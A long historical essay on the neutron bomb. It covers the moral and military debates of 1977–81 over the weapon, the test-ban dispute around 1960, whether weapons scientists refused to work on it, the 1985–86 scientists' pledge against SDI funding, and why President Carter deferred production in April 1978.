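Opponents also offered guided missiles as an alternative. By 1981 soldiers could destroy a tank with a single missile, and the federation estimated that one neutron round, at about $1 million, cost as much as 25 of them. Fulwyler did not believe that NATO could ever have enough of these missiles to stop the attack he expected, though Biddle found that a broad range of analysts disagreed with him. The two sides also disagreed about the cost of the warheads. Lehman said that they accounted for about a tenth of the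 billions that senators were quoting, because the launchers were already in place. Scoville had seen a figure of $600 million for the warheads of one type of artillery shell.

Critics could dispute the military need for the neutron bomb and still accept that it would spare some civilians. An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, did both, judging that the claim about reduced civilian casualties looked true so far. The practical objection also has moral consequences, because supporters justified the deaths the weapon would cause by saying it would stop an invasion. If it would not, or if guided missiles could do the same job, that justification fails.

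### Slow death

Many newspapers and politicians in 1977 objected mainly to the way the weapon killed. Among the examples Vardamis collected, the *Washington Post* compared it to "grisly" chemical and biological weapons, *The Christian Science Monitor* called it "morally abhorrent", and Senator John Heinz of Pennsylvania found it "literally dehumanizing". In West Germany, the Social Democrat Egon Bahr called it a perversion. Opponents contrasted a soldier who died instantly from blast with one who might take weeks to die of radiation sickness.

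That comparison makes the older warheads look better than they were, since they also killed by radiation and burns. By Cohen's figures, the ten-kiloton ordinary warhead spreads fatal doses over as much ground as the neutron warhead, but it would kill many of the people there in other ways first, along with others further out. The neutron warhead does spread lower doses more widely, but an opponent who accepted the ordinary warhead could not easily condemn its replacement for killing with neutrons.

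Vardamis thought that the comparison with poison gas confused two different kinds of weapon, because a neutron warhead emits a single flash of radiation and leaves almost no contamination. This is true, but the complaint was about suffering. He also reported that most military planners thought it pointless to debate which way of dying was preferable. But governments have debated that question and banned some weapons as a result. The military analyst Donald Snow, whom Viola quotes, noted that scientists knew little about the long-term effects of neutrons on people, and that using the weapon might come close to breaking states' self-imposed bans on radiological weapons.

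A better version of the argument concerns crews who keep fighting after a fatal dose of radiation. The laws of war forbid weapons that cause suffering with no military purpose. A soldier who receives 650 rads can fight for about two hours and then takes weeks to die, so much of his suffering does nothing to stop the attack. The same objection applies to ordinary nuclear warheads, but it is stronger for the neutron bomb because most of its victims die from radiation. Cohen defends the neutron bomb by comparing it with napalm and shrapnel, but the comparison is as much a reason to object to napalm.

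### People and property

For twenty years, opponents of the neutron bomb repeated a comparison made by the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who said its supporters were like robbers who want to kill a man without getting blood on his suit, so that they can take the suit. Khrushchev was an unlikely person to make this argument, since he had once threatened to blow up the Parthenon. In July 1977 *The New York Times* printed a piece by Yorick Blumenfeld in the voice of a dying victim, who thanks the Americans for leaving his clothes, books and paintings untouched.

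*Scientists Must Oppose the Neutron Bomb and All Military Research* (Rosenthal and Sadanand, 1977) argued that a weapon that killed people and preserved factories would protect profits. It appeared in the magazine of Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists that had grown out of the movement against the Vietnam War. Rosenthal and Sadanand thought both superpowers wanted Western Europe for its industry, workers and markets. They expected the United States to use the bomb against people fighting for independence and socialism too, as they said it had used anti-personnel weapons in Vietnam. They quoted an unnamed military spokesman who said that the army could now "save those cities without destroying them".

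The objection that the neutron bomb kills people but spares buildings assumes that the buildings would survive, and near the explosion they would not. It also treats sparing buildings as the aim, when the main reason for reducing the blast was to protect the people inside. NATO could not protect a German village from a ten-kiloton blast without also protecting the villagers. Still, the weapon's makers invited the objection. Vardamis pointed out that the Pentagon named it the "enhanced radiation" warhead when "reduced blast" would have been just as accurate.

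A more serious form of the worry is that the weapon would also suit an attacker. The federation argued that an invader has at least as much use as a defender for towns that are still standing, so if the Soviet Union built neutron warheads of its own, it might use them to open an attack and threaten worse if NATO replied. This reasoning is better than that of Stratton, who told the House that the weapon was useless for attack because it preserved the territory it was fired on.

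Rosenthal and Sadanand called on scientists to expose and oppose all military research, "in writing and in action", because they thought the profit motive distorted science. They expected a war between the superpowers in which working people on both sides would be "cannon fodder". These objections would have applied even to a perfectly humane weapon.

### The test ban

Opponents in 1977 also feared that the neutron bomb would damage arms control, and it had already caused a dispute on that subject around 1960. The United States and the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear tests in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. In *The future development of nuclear weapons* (*Foreign Affairs*, April 1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson wrote that fission-free weapons might be possible and that the United States should keep exploring and testing until the world had reliable international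 controls. He argued that once people know a terrible weapon is possible, a country can either build it or leave it to chance who does.

Senator Thomas Dodd of Connecticut soon made the idea sound more frightening by saying that such a bomb would work as "a kind of death ray". *U.S.-Soviet Race To Make "Death Ray" Bomb*, a June 1960 report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, cited civilian scientists who put the odds of detecting a secret Soviet neutron test at a million to one, which would make any ban unenforceable. Thomas Murray, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that the moratorium had stopped American progress while the Soviet Union presumably kept working.

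Physicists who supported a test ban were angry. TIME's *New Bomb?* quoted Hans Bethe, one of the chief developers of the hydrogen bomb, who called Murray's warning an attempt "to divert public opinion from the real issue", a treaty that could lead to disarmament. Isidor Rabi, another leading physicist, said that Murray was "technically not qualified" to discuss the matter. They objected to people using the neutron bomb as a reason to resume testing, and neither man's reply dealt with whether the weapon was cruel or would lower the nuclear threshold.

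The argument went on for two more years. In *The future of nuclear tests* (Bethe and Teller, 1961), Bethe argued for ending tests, Teller argued for continuing them, and each answered the other. Dodd told the Senate that without the neutron bomb the country might have to choose between surrender and all-out war. But TIME's *Is the Neutron Bomb Ready?* reported that scientists and officials with access to classified information did not consider the weapon a good reason to test, because its development was not yet advanced enough to need a test explosion. In January 1962, after the Soviet Union had resumed testing, Bethe still said there was "very little to learn", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Value Of A-Tests Much Exaggerated*.

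The Soviet Union broke the moratorium in September 1961, and within about two years Livermore had tested a neutron device. Neither of the outcomes the two sides had feared, surrender and all-out war, came about. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned all tests except underground ones, which were enough to develop the neutron bomb.

By 1977 critics worried about the weapon's effect on other negotiations. Wolf Graf von Baudissin, a retired West German general, warned that it could obstruct talks on strategic arms and on troop numbers in Europe. The *Washington Post* thought it would undercut American efforts to persuade other countries to do without nuclear weapons. Heinz used strong language about the weapon itself, but his complaint was more modest. Congress had not received the arms control impact statement required by law, and most House members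 had voted for the money without knowing it was in the budget.

Several senators, including Sam Nunn of Georgia and Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York, replied that the weapon would be a valuable bargaining chip with the Soviet Union. Paul Warnke, whose agency had to write the missing statement, had testified before taking office that small nuclear weapons weakened deterrence by lowering the nuclear threshold. In the statement, however, his agency found only a "marginal effect" on arms control, and by the autumn he also supported production. Viola does not establish why he changed his mind.

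### The churches

In November 1977 the governing board of the US National Council of Churches called for an end to funding for the neutron bomb, the cruise missile, the Trident submarine, the MX missile and a new strategic warhead. The board also supported a halt to all production of nuclear weapons, and it gave no reason for treating the neutron bomb differently from the others. The World Council of Churches went further in 1983, when it called the deployment of any nuclear weapon "a crime against humanity". Fewer than five of its 835 delegates voted against the statement, according to Spencer's *Churches protest arms race* (1983).

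The neutron bomb was a harder case for Christians who accepted that some wars are just. *The Tablet*, a Catholic weekly in London, admitted that from one point of view it looked like "the answer to a moral theologian's prayer", since it promised to kill soldiers and spare civilians. The paper was still disturbed that the weapon might lower the threshold of nuclear war. The National Council of Churches did not face that dilemma, because it also wanted to remove the several thousand older warheads that would have stayed in Europe if Carter had only cancelled the neutron bomb.

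## Did the scientists who worked on it refuse?

There is no good evidence for the version of the neutron bomb's story in which its own researchers abandoned it on moral grounds. The scientists who conceived and designed the weapon spent about twenty years promoting it, often to officials who did not want it, and nearly all the scientists who publicly opposed it worked outside the programme. A few years later, thousands of American physicists and engineers did refuse to work on another military project, missile defence.

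### Scientists for and against

| Scientist | Connection to the programme | Position on the neutron bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel Cohen | RAND analyst and consultant to Livermore | Proposed it in 1958 and defended it until he died in 2010 |
| Edward Teller | Physicist at Livermore | Urged the laboratory to work on it from about 1957 |
| Harold Agnew | Director of Los Alamos | Defended it in the *Bulletin*, December 1977 |
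| J. Carson Mark | Head of weapons design at Los Alamos, 1947–73 | Doubted in 1981 that it would stop many tanks |
| Hugh DeWitt | Theoretical physicist at Livermore from 1957, never a weapons designer | Sat on the council of the Federation of American Scientists when it opposed the weapon in 1981 |
| Hans Bethe | A chief developer of the hydrogen bomb | Opposed the nuclear tests that its supporters wanted, 1960–62 |
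| Herbert Scoville | Former technical director of the Pentagon's special weapons project | Opposed it on television, July 1977 |
| Frank Rosenthal and Sadu Sadanand | None; members of Science for the People | Called on scientists to oppose it, late 1977 |
| Frank von Hippel | None; chairman of the Federation of American Scientists | Led the federation when it opposed the weapon in 1981 |

The people closest to the weapon were its strongest supporters. Gizmodo reports that Cohen and his colleagues at the laboratories lobbied for it for years. Livermore went on to design a third neutron weapon, a shell for the Army's 155-millimetre gun, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but the government settled for an ordinary nuclear shell that it could convert later.

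Critics thought the laboratories were behaving like businesses. The Federation of American Scientists called the neutron bomb "further product differentiation by weapon builders" who needed something new to sell in a saturated market. DeWitt gave a similar account from inside Livermore, writing in *At Peace With the Bomb* (1989) that laboratory managers went to Washington to "sell" ideas for new nuclear weapons to Congress and the armed services, and came back with lucrative contracts. But he was describing the laboratories in general, and Cohen, at least, plainly believed in the neutron bomb.

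DeWitt came closest to being an objector inside the laboratories. In the mid-1970s he decided that the American weapons establishment wanted the arms race to go on indefinitely, and he began to criticise it in public. He wrote that the laboratory had not welcomed his criticism and that speaking out had done little for his career. But he kept his job, and because he had never designed weapons, he was never in a position to refuse work on the neutron warhead.

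Mark's criticism was narrower. He questioned only the weapon's usefulness, telling Biddle he had doubts about how many tanks each warhead would affect. By then he no longer ran weapons design at Los Alamos.

A few people left the laboratories or turned against their work, but no one is reported to have done so over the neutron bomb. Sheff's *Theodore B. Taylor* profiles a Los Alamos bomb designer who later changed his mind about nuclear weapons in general. Andreas Toupadakis, a chemist, resigned from Livermore's nuclear weapons programme in January 2000. *Scientist quits Lawrence Livermore Lab and Condemns Nuclear Weapons* reports that he published an open letter asking everyone from secretaries and custodians to scientists to withhold their skills from weapons work. According to CPEO (2001), a second Livermore employee, named Trotts, resigned two days after reading that the laboratory's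 computer models had helped to modify a bomb to penetrate the ground. By then the United States had withdrawn its neutron warheads and was dismantling them.

Most of the scientists who campaigned against the neutron bomb had no part in making it. Rosenthal and Sadanand, writing as outsiders in 1977, recalled that scientists had exposed war research during the Vietnam War and asked what scientists could do this time. They did not mention anyone who had refused to work on the bomb, though such a person would have been their best example.

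Physicists had already opposed the system that carried the first neutron warhead. In 1969 an activist group polled physicists at the annual meeting of the American Physical Society, their main professional body. The historian Bridger (2011) reports in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* that 76% of the 1,216 who voted opposed Safeguard, the missile defence system that used the Sprint interceptor. The year before, Bethe and another physicist, Richard Garwin, had argued on grounds unrelated to neutrons that an attacker could overwhelm such a defence with decoys and other inexpensive countermeasures, and that the defence would upset the balance of deterrence.

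### Conscience at Livermore

The best evidence about the people who designed the neutron bomb comes from the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson. As a young man he feared he would die in a nuclear war. Then he debated a Livermore scientist at a local high school and found, according to MIT News, that the man passionately believed his work was "important and honorable". In 1987 Gusterson moved to Livermore to study the weapons scientists.

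Gusterson, in *Nuclear Rites* (1996), found that many of the scientists were Christians convinced that their work was moral, and that some were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. He also asked the laboratory's staff what they thought of the protesters who held daily vigils at its gates in the early 1980s. According to Bridger's summary of his findings, the protests strengthened many employees' belief that nuclear weapons offered the best hope of preventing war. Cohen had defended the neutron bomb in much the same way.

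DeWitt, who had worked among these scientists for three decades, thought they reflected less. In his view, the possible use of nuclear weapons was so remote from the designers' minds that they were unlikely to lose sleep over it. They enjoyed the technical problems, the jobs were secure and well paid, and people without hawkish views did not reach senior positions. The disagreement is not surprising, since Gusterson was asking people to explain their ethics and DeWitt was describing colleagues whose managers he had fought for years. Both accounts suggest that the laboratory's scientists were unlikely to revolt on moral grounds.

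Nobody appears to have published an account of a scientist at Livermore or Los Alamos refusing to work on the neutron bomb. This is only weak evidence that nobody refused, because the work was secret and a physicist who asked for another assignment or turned down a job would have had little reason to announce it. Gusterson arrived about thirty years after Livermore started on the weapon, so he could easily have missed people who left early. Some well-known refusals were quiet too. Bridger describes how George Kistiakowsky, formerly President Eisenhower's science adviser, and several colleagues stopped advising the government because of the Vietnam War, and criticised the war mostly in letters to other scientists.

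The lack of reported refusals is much better evidence that there was no collective refusal than that no individual refused. In 1977 and 1978 reporters, senators and activists were looking for arguments against the weapon, and a wave of resignations at Livermore would have given them a strong one. The laboratories also had enough staff to finish the work, since two neutron warheads went into production in 1981.

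Few scientists seem to have refused to work on earlier weapons either. Victor Weisskopf, who worked on the atomic bomb, recalled that the thought of quitting "did not even cross my mind" after Germany surrendered. Bridger names one physicist on the project who objected to continuing, Joseph Rotblat. After the war, Leo Szilard and Norbert Wiener moved into fields further from weapons, but most physicists and chemists did not.

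### The pledge against Star Wars

In 1983 President Reagan called for a defensive shield that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, grew into a proposed five-year, $26 billion research programme, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* (1985). Part of the money was for universities, and SDI officials began recruiting academic scientists.

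The refusal began in May 1985, when Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student at Cornell, and David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher there, started a campaign against accepting SDI grants, as Physics Today reported that July. At the University of Illinois, the physicists John Kogut and Michael Weissman started a separate petition. The two groups then agreed on a joint text. *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Thomsen 2018), a teaching case on research ethics, reprints it in full.

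The signers called SDI "ill-conceived and dangerous". They argued that a reliable defence of the American population against a Soviet attack was not technically feasible, and that a more limited defence would only speed up the arms race, because the Soviet Union would respond with more missiles and more defences of its own. A limited defence would also put existing arms control agreements at risk, they said. They described the programme as a step towards the kind of weapons and strategy "likely to trigger a nuclear holocaust".

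The signers also explained why individual researchers should turn down the money. SDI officials openly admitted that they might classify any successful project, which threatened academic freedom. Even researchers who opposed SDI would, by taking part, lend a university's name to the programme while its managers were using prestigious institutions to win votes in Congress. The signers therefore promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", and encouraged others to join them.

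University leaders also worried about implied endorsement. In June 1985 MIT's president, Paul Gray, accused the Pentagon of using research contracts to make it look as if universities supported SDI, and told graduating students, "This university will not be so used." Cornell required its researchers' proposals to SDI to state that the university did not permit classified research and that sponsors could not use its name for publicity.

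The campaign spread quickly. By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed, according to Physics Today. In October, NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* reported that 75% of Princeton's physics faculty and 60% of its mathematicians had signed. About a third of Harvard's physicists signed, and several told The Harvard Crimson that they could not remember a similar outpouring since the Vietnam War (*A Commendable Stand*, 1985).

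By May 1986 the organisers had signatures from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, including a majority of the faculty in 59 physics departments. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* listed the Nobel laureates Philip Anderson, Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, Carlo Rubbia and Steven Weinberg among the signers. Kogut later counted nearly 7,000 signers in more than 110 departments in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*. They included 21 Nobel laureates and almost 60% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments.

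Morality was only part of their reason. Sheldon Glashow of Harvard, one of the laureates who signed, told Physics Today that his colleagues found the idea of a foolproof shield more insulting to their scientific judgement than to their moral sensibilities. Most signers had no general objection to military work, and many ordinarily accepted other military funding. They refused this programme because they considered it both unworkable and dangerous.

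The boycott went beyond ordinary opinion among physicists, as a survey in early 1986 showed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, hired a polling firm to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. They called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29% and opposed deploying it by 62% to 23%. But more of them approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine, the cruise missile and the Stealth bomber. They also favoured basic laboratory research on SDI by 77% to 21%, although the pledge ruled out even that research if SDI paid for it.

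### Critics of the pledge

Some critics of the boycott disliked SDI too. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina said he was deeply concerned about the programme's goals. But academic life depends on researchers judging one another's work, and he feared it would suffer if they also began to judge which causes were just. According to Joseph Ballantyne, Cornell's vice-president for research, some opponents of SDI had first wanted to ban the research from campus. He believed they gave up because a ban would have been an administrative nightmare and set a dangerous precedent. The pledge avoided those problems by leaving the choice to individuals, but it did not remove the pressure from colleagues that worried Ruina.

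It was also unclear how much the signers were giving up. *Interface with the Public*, a discussion guide from the American Physical Society, includes the question of whether it is misleading to renounce SDI money one would never have applied for. A graduate student living on a civilian grant lost nothing by signing, but others took more of a risk. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told senators in July 1985 that he was "not particularly interested" in funding people who vocally rejected the department's aims, even for basic research.

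Some scientists supported SDI. Teller had lobbied Reagan for missile defence since the late 1960s. Agnew joined the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World, a group of around 90 scientists who thought it unscientific to oppose SDI so early. Like Cohen, its members also defended a weapon as the more humane choice, saying that a system to protect people from nuclear attack made "good common and good moral sense".

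### What the pledge achieved

The boycott did not deprive SDI of researchers. In *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (Los Angeles Times, 1986), James Ionson, the SDI office's chief scientist, said it would have no impact because most signers worked in fields the programme did not need. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the office had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research from universities in the first months of 1986 and could fund only 10% of them. Gronlund herself conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work. Major contracts also went to Livermore, Los Alamos and companies such as Lockheed, where the pledge had little effect.

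Refusals at universities had moved military work elsewhere before. Protests against the Vietnam War made MIT and Harvard awkward places for weapons research, and Asa Knowles, the president of Northeastern University, saw an opportunity. In 1970 he told representatives of companies including Dow Chemical and Du Pont that his students were likely to be more sympathetic to the establishment. Bridger found that Northeastern greatly expanded its research contracts during the 1970s.

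But the signers mainly wanted to persuade Congress and the public. Kogut claimed that the campaign had convinced many members of Congress, but it is hard to separate the pledge's influence from that of the technical criticism published at the same time. In 1984 a study for the congressional Office of Technology Assessment found the prospect of a near-perfect defence too remote to be the basis of policy. In 1987 the American Physical Society published a highly critical review of the laser and particle-beam weapons SDI hoped to use. The pledge probably helped by making it difficult for officials to say that scientists supported the programme. The United States spent billions of dollars on the research but never built the shield Reagan had described.

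### Why physicists organised against SDI

Unlike the neutron bomb, SDI depended on recruiting university scientists. A professor could refuse SDI money by not applying, and could say so publicly without breaking secrecy rules. Two classified laboratories developed the neutron bomb, and Livermore had tested a neutron device in 1962, fifteen years before most Americans heard of the weapon. By 1977 a university physicist who objected to the weapon had no funding for it to turn down. Physicists could have boycotted all Pentagon funding in protest, as Rosenthal and Sadanand might have wished, but that would have been a far greater sacrifice.

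Physicists were also much more confident that SDI would fail. The neutron bomb worked, and experts disagreed about whether it would be useful in a war. Physicists could use their professional judgement to say that the shield promised by SDI was impossible, and 83% of those in the 1986 survey agreed that the Soviet Union could find ways to defeat a system that worked against its existing weapons. SDI also threatened the logic of deterrence that many weapons scientists used to justify their careers, whereas supporters of the neutron bomb could present it as strengthening deterrence.

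The campaign against SDI also benefited from good timing. By 1985 there was a large movement to freeze nuclear arsenals, which included scientists' groups that had grown out of opposition to the Vietnam War. A 1982 protest in New York had drawn a million people. The neutron bomb's opponents had no movement of that size to join in the United States in 1977, though one was growing by 1981, when Reagan ordered production. Even then, scientists petitioned against nuclear war in general and did not organise a refusal to work on the neutron bomb.

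The clearest sign that the workplace mattered comes from SDI's opponents in government and industrial laboratories. In 1986 about a dozen scientists, including Mark, the former head of weapons design at Los Alamos, sponsored a separate appeal for these laboratories' current and former staff. *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986) expressed "serious concerns" about SDI. Its sponsors wanted Congress to limit the programme to exploratory research, but they did not ask anyone to refuse the work. According to Physics Today, laboratory employees had little control over where their funding came from, so for some of them signing a pledge like the one at Cornell would have amounted to promising to resign.

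## Why Carter deferred production in 1978

On 7 April 1978, ten months after most Americans first heard of the neutron bomb, President Carter announced that he would defer its production. Congress had voted the money for it in November 1977, and no revolt by scientists had stopped it.

The declassified papers support the view that Carter deferred production because he came to think the neutron bomb added little to NATO's defences, and he would not take the blame for building it unless European governments openly committed themselves to accepting it. The decision surprised nearly everyone who worked for him, and people still disagree about his reasons. The most popular explanation is that his conscience would not allow it. Others credit the public outcry or a Soviet propaganda campaign, or blame a failed bargain inside NATO.

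### The story in the *Post*

On 6 June 1977 the *Washington Post* ran a front-page story by Walter Pincus headlined "Neutron Killer Warhead Buried in ERDA Budget". ERDA was the Energy Research and Development Administration. Pincus wrote that the United States was about to produce its first battlefield nuclear weapon "specifically designed to kill people through the release of neutrons".

Viola, following an earlier study by Vincent Auger, found no credible evidence that the military had slipped the weapon into the budget in secret, although the headline suggested that somebody had hidden it. But Carter learned about it when the public did. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, and James Schlesinger, the energy secretary, who had backed the weapon under President Ford, already knew about it, but neither expected trouble. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, said the administration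 was "quite unprepared for the political storm that hit".

The story put Carter in an awkward position. He had promised at his inauguration to work towards eliminating all nuclear weapons, so approving a new one would have looked like a betrayal. On 30 June he cancelled the B-1 bomber, and rejecting a second weapon so soon would have helped opponents who called him weak on defence. At a news conference on 12 July, he said that the neutron warhead was "not a new concept at all" and that he had not decided whether to deploy it. He still asked Congress to fund the warhead, and the Senate voted to do so the next day.

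By then other publications had taken up the story. The *Boston Globe* called the weapon a symbol of "the moral idiocy of military technocrats", and the *Nation* called it a rare glimpse into the military mind. Some supported the weapon, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine the coverage was inflammatory overall. A 1984 Harvard study, *The Press and the Neutron Bomb*, concluded that the reports following the *Post*'s story led to a political storm in the United States and mass protests in Europe.

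Brown said that without the Pincus articles, neutron warheads "would have been deployed and nobody ...". He was probably right. The historian Sherri Wasserman noted that Pincus had revealed nothing very new and nothing that officials had deliberately concealed, and the neutron warhead on the Sprint interceptor had caused little protest. Without the articles, Carter would also have had no reason to interfere with a programme he did not know about.

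But the outcry at home does not explain Carter's decision. In August 1977 Americans favoured building the weapon by 44% to 37%, and in November Congress approved the money with minimal debate in the House and a voice vote in the Senate. In 1978 opposition reached 47%, still short of a majority. Air & Space Forces Magazine does not give the month of the later poll, so some of the change may have been a response to Carter's deferral.

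James Goodby, who worked on European affairs at the State Department, said in his ADST interview that Carter had "a free ride" at home and could have made whatever decision he liked. When reporters learned in the spring of 1978 that Carter was leaning against production, 62 members of Congress signed a letter of support written by Representative Ted Weiss, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. They were a small minority of Congress, and the loudest complaints after the announcement came from people who wanted the weapon.

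### The Soviet campaign

The Soviet Union at once warned of "grave dangers for international peace", called the weapon a capitalist bomb and proposed a treaty to ban it. David Jones of the U.S. mission to NATO recalled in his ADST interview how American diplomats answered the charge that the bomb killed people and preserved property. They said it ought to suit Communists best, since it would get rid of the capitalists and leave their factories standing.

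The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, also wrote to NATO governments urging them to resist deployment. In early 1978 the Conservative MP Winston Churchill, the wartime prime minister's grandson, asked the British government to tell Brezhnev that it would not bow to such pressure. According to Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates, the minister replied that Britain's position had not changed and that the prime minister would reply "at the appropriate time".

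On 16 November 1977 David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, told a White House meeting that the United States could not give up the neutron bomb because it could not let the Soviet propaganda campaign against the weapon succeed. Viola also cites a May 1978 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies, on how the Soviet Union had used Carter's inaugural promise against him.

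The title of InsideHook's *Inside a ‘$100 Million’ Russian Propaganda Operation, 40 Years Ago* gives one estimate of the campaign's cost. Even if that figure is accurate, it measures only Soviet spending, not how many Europeans changed their minds.

Europeans got the idea of a bomb that killed people and spared buildings from American newspapers, but much of their opposition began in Europe. West Germans had feared battlefield nuclear weapons since at least the Carte Blanche exercise of 1955. Jones remembered that the left was hostile to nuclear weapons and NATO wherever he went in Europe.

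Doubts extended well beyond the left. In March 1978 Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, told Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, that the Netherlands, Norway, Denmark and Belgium had reservations about production, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram from the Embassy in the United Kingdom*. Schmidt's foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, belonged to a liberal party and was not sympathetic to Moscow. George Vest, a State Department official who saw him that month, said that Genscher was relieved to see the weapon go. Soviet money presumably helped organise and amplify such feelings, but it is very unlikely to have created them.

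The campaign probably made it harder for Carter to cancel the weapon. His advisers warned him that cancellation would give the Soviet Union a victory, and Viola cites Carter's reluctance to look weak as one reason he deferred production instead.

### Who would decide first

The neutron bomb was useless to the United States unless an ally agreed to host it. Susan Klingaman, a State Department desk officer, called the resulting argument "kind of a circular thing". The United States did not want to produce the weapon unless a European country would take it, and European governments did not want to say they would take it until the United States decided to produce it.

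In mid-September 1977 Carter telephoned Schmidt, mainly to offer support after terrorists had kidnapped a leading West German industrialist. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* paraphrases the call. Schmidt advised him not to press the Europeans on the neutron bomb, because they would come round with time and pressing them now might bring "latent negative attitudes" to the surface. Carter answered that the weapon had advantages, but he did not want to go ahead and "get shot down later as some sort of international ogre". He was especially worried about criticism from European leaders.

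Carter therefore asked the allies to commit to deployment first. The *Los Angeles Times* described this as a refusal to let the Europeans "have it both ways". If they thought the weapon useful, they would have to say so publicly and accept the political consequences.

Schmidt thought it was unfair that the United States was in effect asking West Germany to decide whether to produce a nuclear weapon, when West Germany had agreed by treaty not to have any of its own. He told the American ambassador, Walter Stoessel, so on 23 January 1978, and Stoessel reported the conversation in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany*. Schmidt wanted Carter to make the decision alone and then offer to trade the weapon away in arms control talks. If the talks failed and NATO had to deploy it, Schmidt said, Carter could rely on him.

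Stoessel replied that the two decisions could not be separated, because the weapon could only be used in Europe. Schmidt was not convinced. He pointed out that the United States had built nuclear land mines and certain missiles without any assurance that it could deploy them there.

Carter and Schmidt each had reasonable grounds for wanting the other to go first. Under Schmidt's plan, Carter would have paid for an unpopular weapon based on a private promise from a politician whose own party disliked the weapon. Under Carter's plan, Schmidt would have had to ask publicly for nuclear weapons to use on German soil. According to Goodby, West German governments also had a long-standing policy of avoiding "singularity", or being the only ally to accept a particular kind of nuclear weapon.

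By March 1978 diplomats had found a compromise. The allies would agree that the United States should produce the weapon, and NATO would then offer not to deploy it if the Soviet Union made a concession. The diplomats had not settled what to ask for, though they had discussed cuts in Soviet tanks or limits on the SS-20, a new missile that could reach all of Western Europe. If the Soviet Union refused, NATO would deploy the weapon in Europe, including West Germany.

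The agreement also let reluctant governments stay silent. The Dutch would not veto it, and Italy, Denmark and Norway could accept it tacitly. NATO's secretary general, Joseph Luns, would announce the result in the alliance's name after meetings of the North Atlantic Council, its governing body, in the week of 20 March.

### The cancelled meeting

On Friday 17 March, Carter's advisers sent him a memorandum describing what would happen the following week. He spent the weekend in Georgia, where he went fishing. When Goodby reached his office on Monday morning, he found a note on his desk saying the president had cancelled the meeting.

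Goodby's explanation was that Carter had somehow not realised until the last moment that NATO was about to decide. He heard that Carter met Brzezinski, Brown and the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, that Monday and "chewed them out" for committing him to something he did not want. Carter may well have missed how close the announcement was, but he knew the issue well, having discussed it with Schmidt in September and approved a recommendation from his advisers in November.

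The *New York Times* reported that Carter had read the draft agreement and found the allies' assurances vague and their commitment unreliable. This seems the better explanation, because he had spent six months asking the allies to support the weapon openly, and the compromise allowed several of them to say nothing. Richard Burt, who covered the story for the *Times*, agreed on *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report* that the president's insistence on openness had caused the problem.

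Vest heard another explanation from Stuart Eizenstat, Carter's domestic policy adviser, who said that, according to Carter, Brzezinski had warned the president that the Germans were going to back out. There is reason to doubt this story, because it passed through several people before Vest repeated it years later, and because Brzezinski was trying to save the weapon at the time of the supposed warning. If Carter did believe the Germans would back out, he was wrong. On 31 March, Christopher, Stoessel and Vest went to Schmidt's house in Hamburg to tell him that Carter was leaning against production. Schmidt wanted the president to know that West Germany had fully agreed to the plan before 20 March, including eventual deployment on its own soil.

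Accounts of Schmidt's mood that day differ. Christopher cabled that Schmidt took the news "relatively calmly" and was cheerful by the end, showing his visitors souvenirs of California and Texas. Stoessel also reported at the time that Schmidt had been calm and positive. Vest recalled Schmidt telling them coolly that he had personally threatened to resign to make his government accept the weapon. By Vest's account, he and Stoessel explained to Christopher on the way out that Schmidt was too shocked to lose his temper. The cables are better evidence of what the men said, but Vest's version is probably a better guide to what Schmidt felt, since several American diplomats remembered that he never trusted Carter again.

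The cable also shows that Schmidt influenced the announcement. He asked that Carter present the decision as his own sovereign choice, and advised against mentioning divisions in the alliance or in public opinion. Christopher asked whether a decision against the weapon might at least encourage the Soviet Union to behave better in general. Schmidt replied by asking what the United States had got for giving up the B-1.

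### The statement of 7 April

Carter had by now decided to cancel the weapon. Brzezinski had written to him on 24 March to argue against cancellation, and over the next two weeks Carter's advisers persuaded him to defer production instead.

In *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President* (1978), Carter said that he had decided "to defer production of weapons with enhanced radiation effects". He would make the final decision later, based partly on whether the Soviet Union showed "restraint" in its arms programmes and deployments. Meanwhile, he ordered the Defense Department to modernise the Lance warhead and the eight-inch artillery system, "leaving open the option of installing the enhanced radiation elements".

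When Carter deferred production, he set no date for the final decision and did not say what would count as Soviet restraint. He also did not ask for a particular concession, such as one on the tanks or SS-20 missiles in the March plan. A Reuter report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, described Carter as waiting to see whether the Russians would trade military concessions, but he had made them no offer to accept. According to Viola, the government went on to make the components of neutron warheads but did not assemble them.

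Carter gave no reason for the deferral when he announced it. He did not describe the weapon as cruel, mention German civilians or refer to the risk of nuclear war. These concerns may still have mattered to him, since Schmidt had advised him to keep the announcement simple. But the text of the announcement does not support citing the deferral as a government's moral rejection of a weapon.

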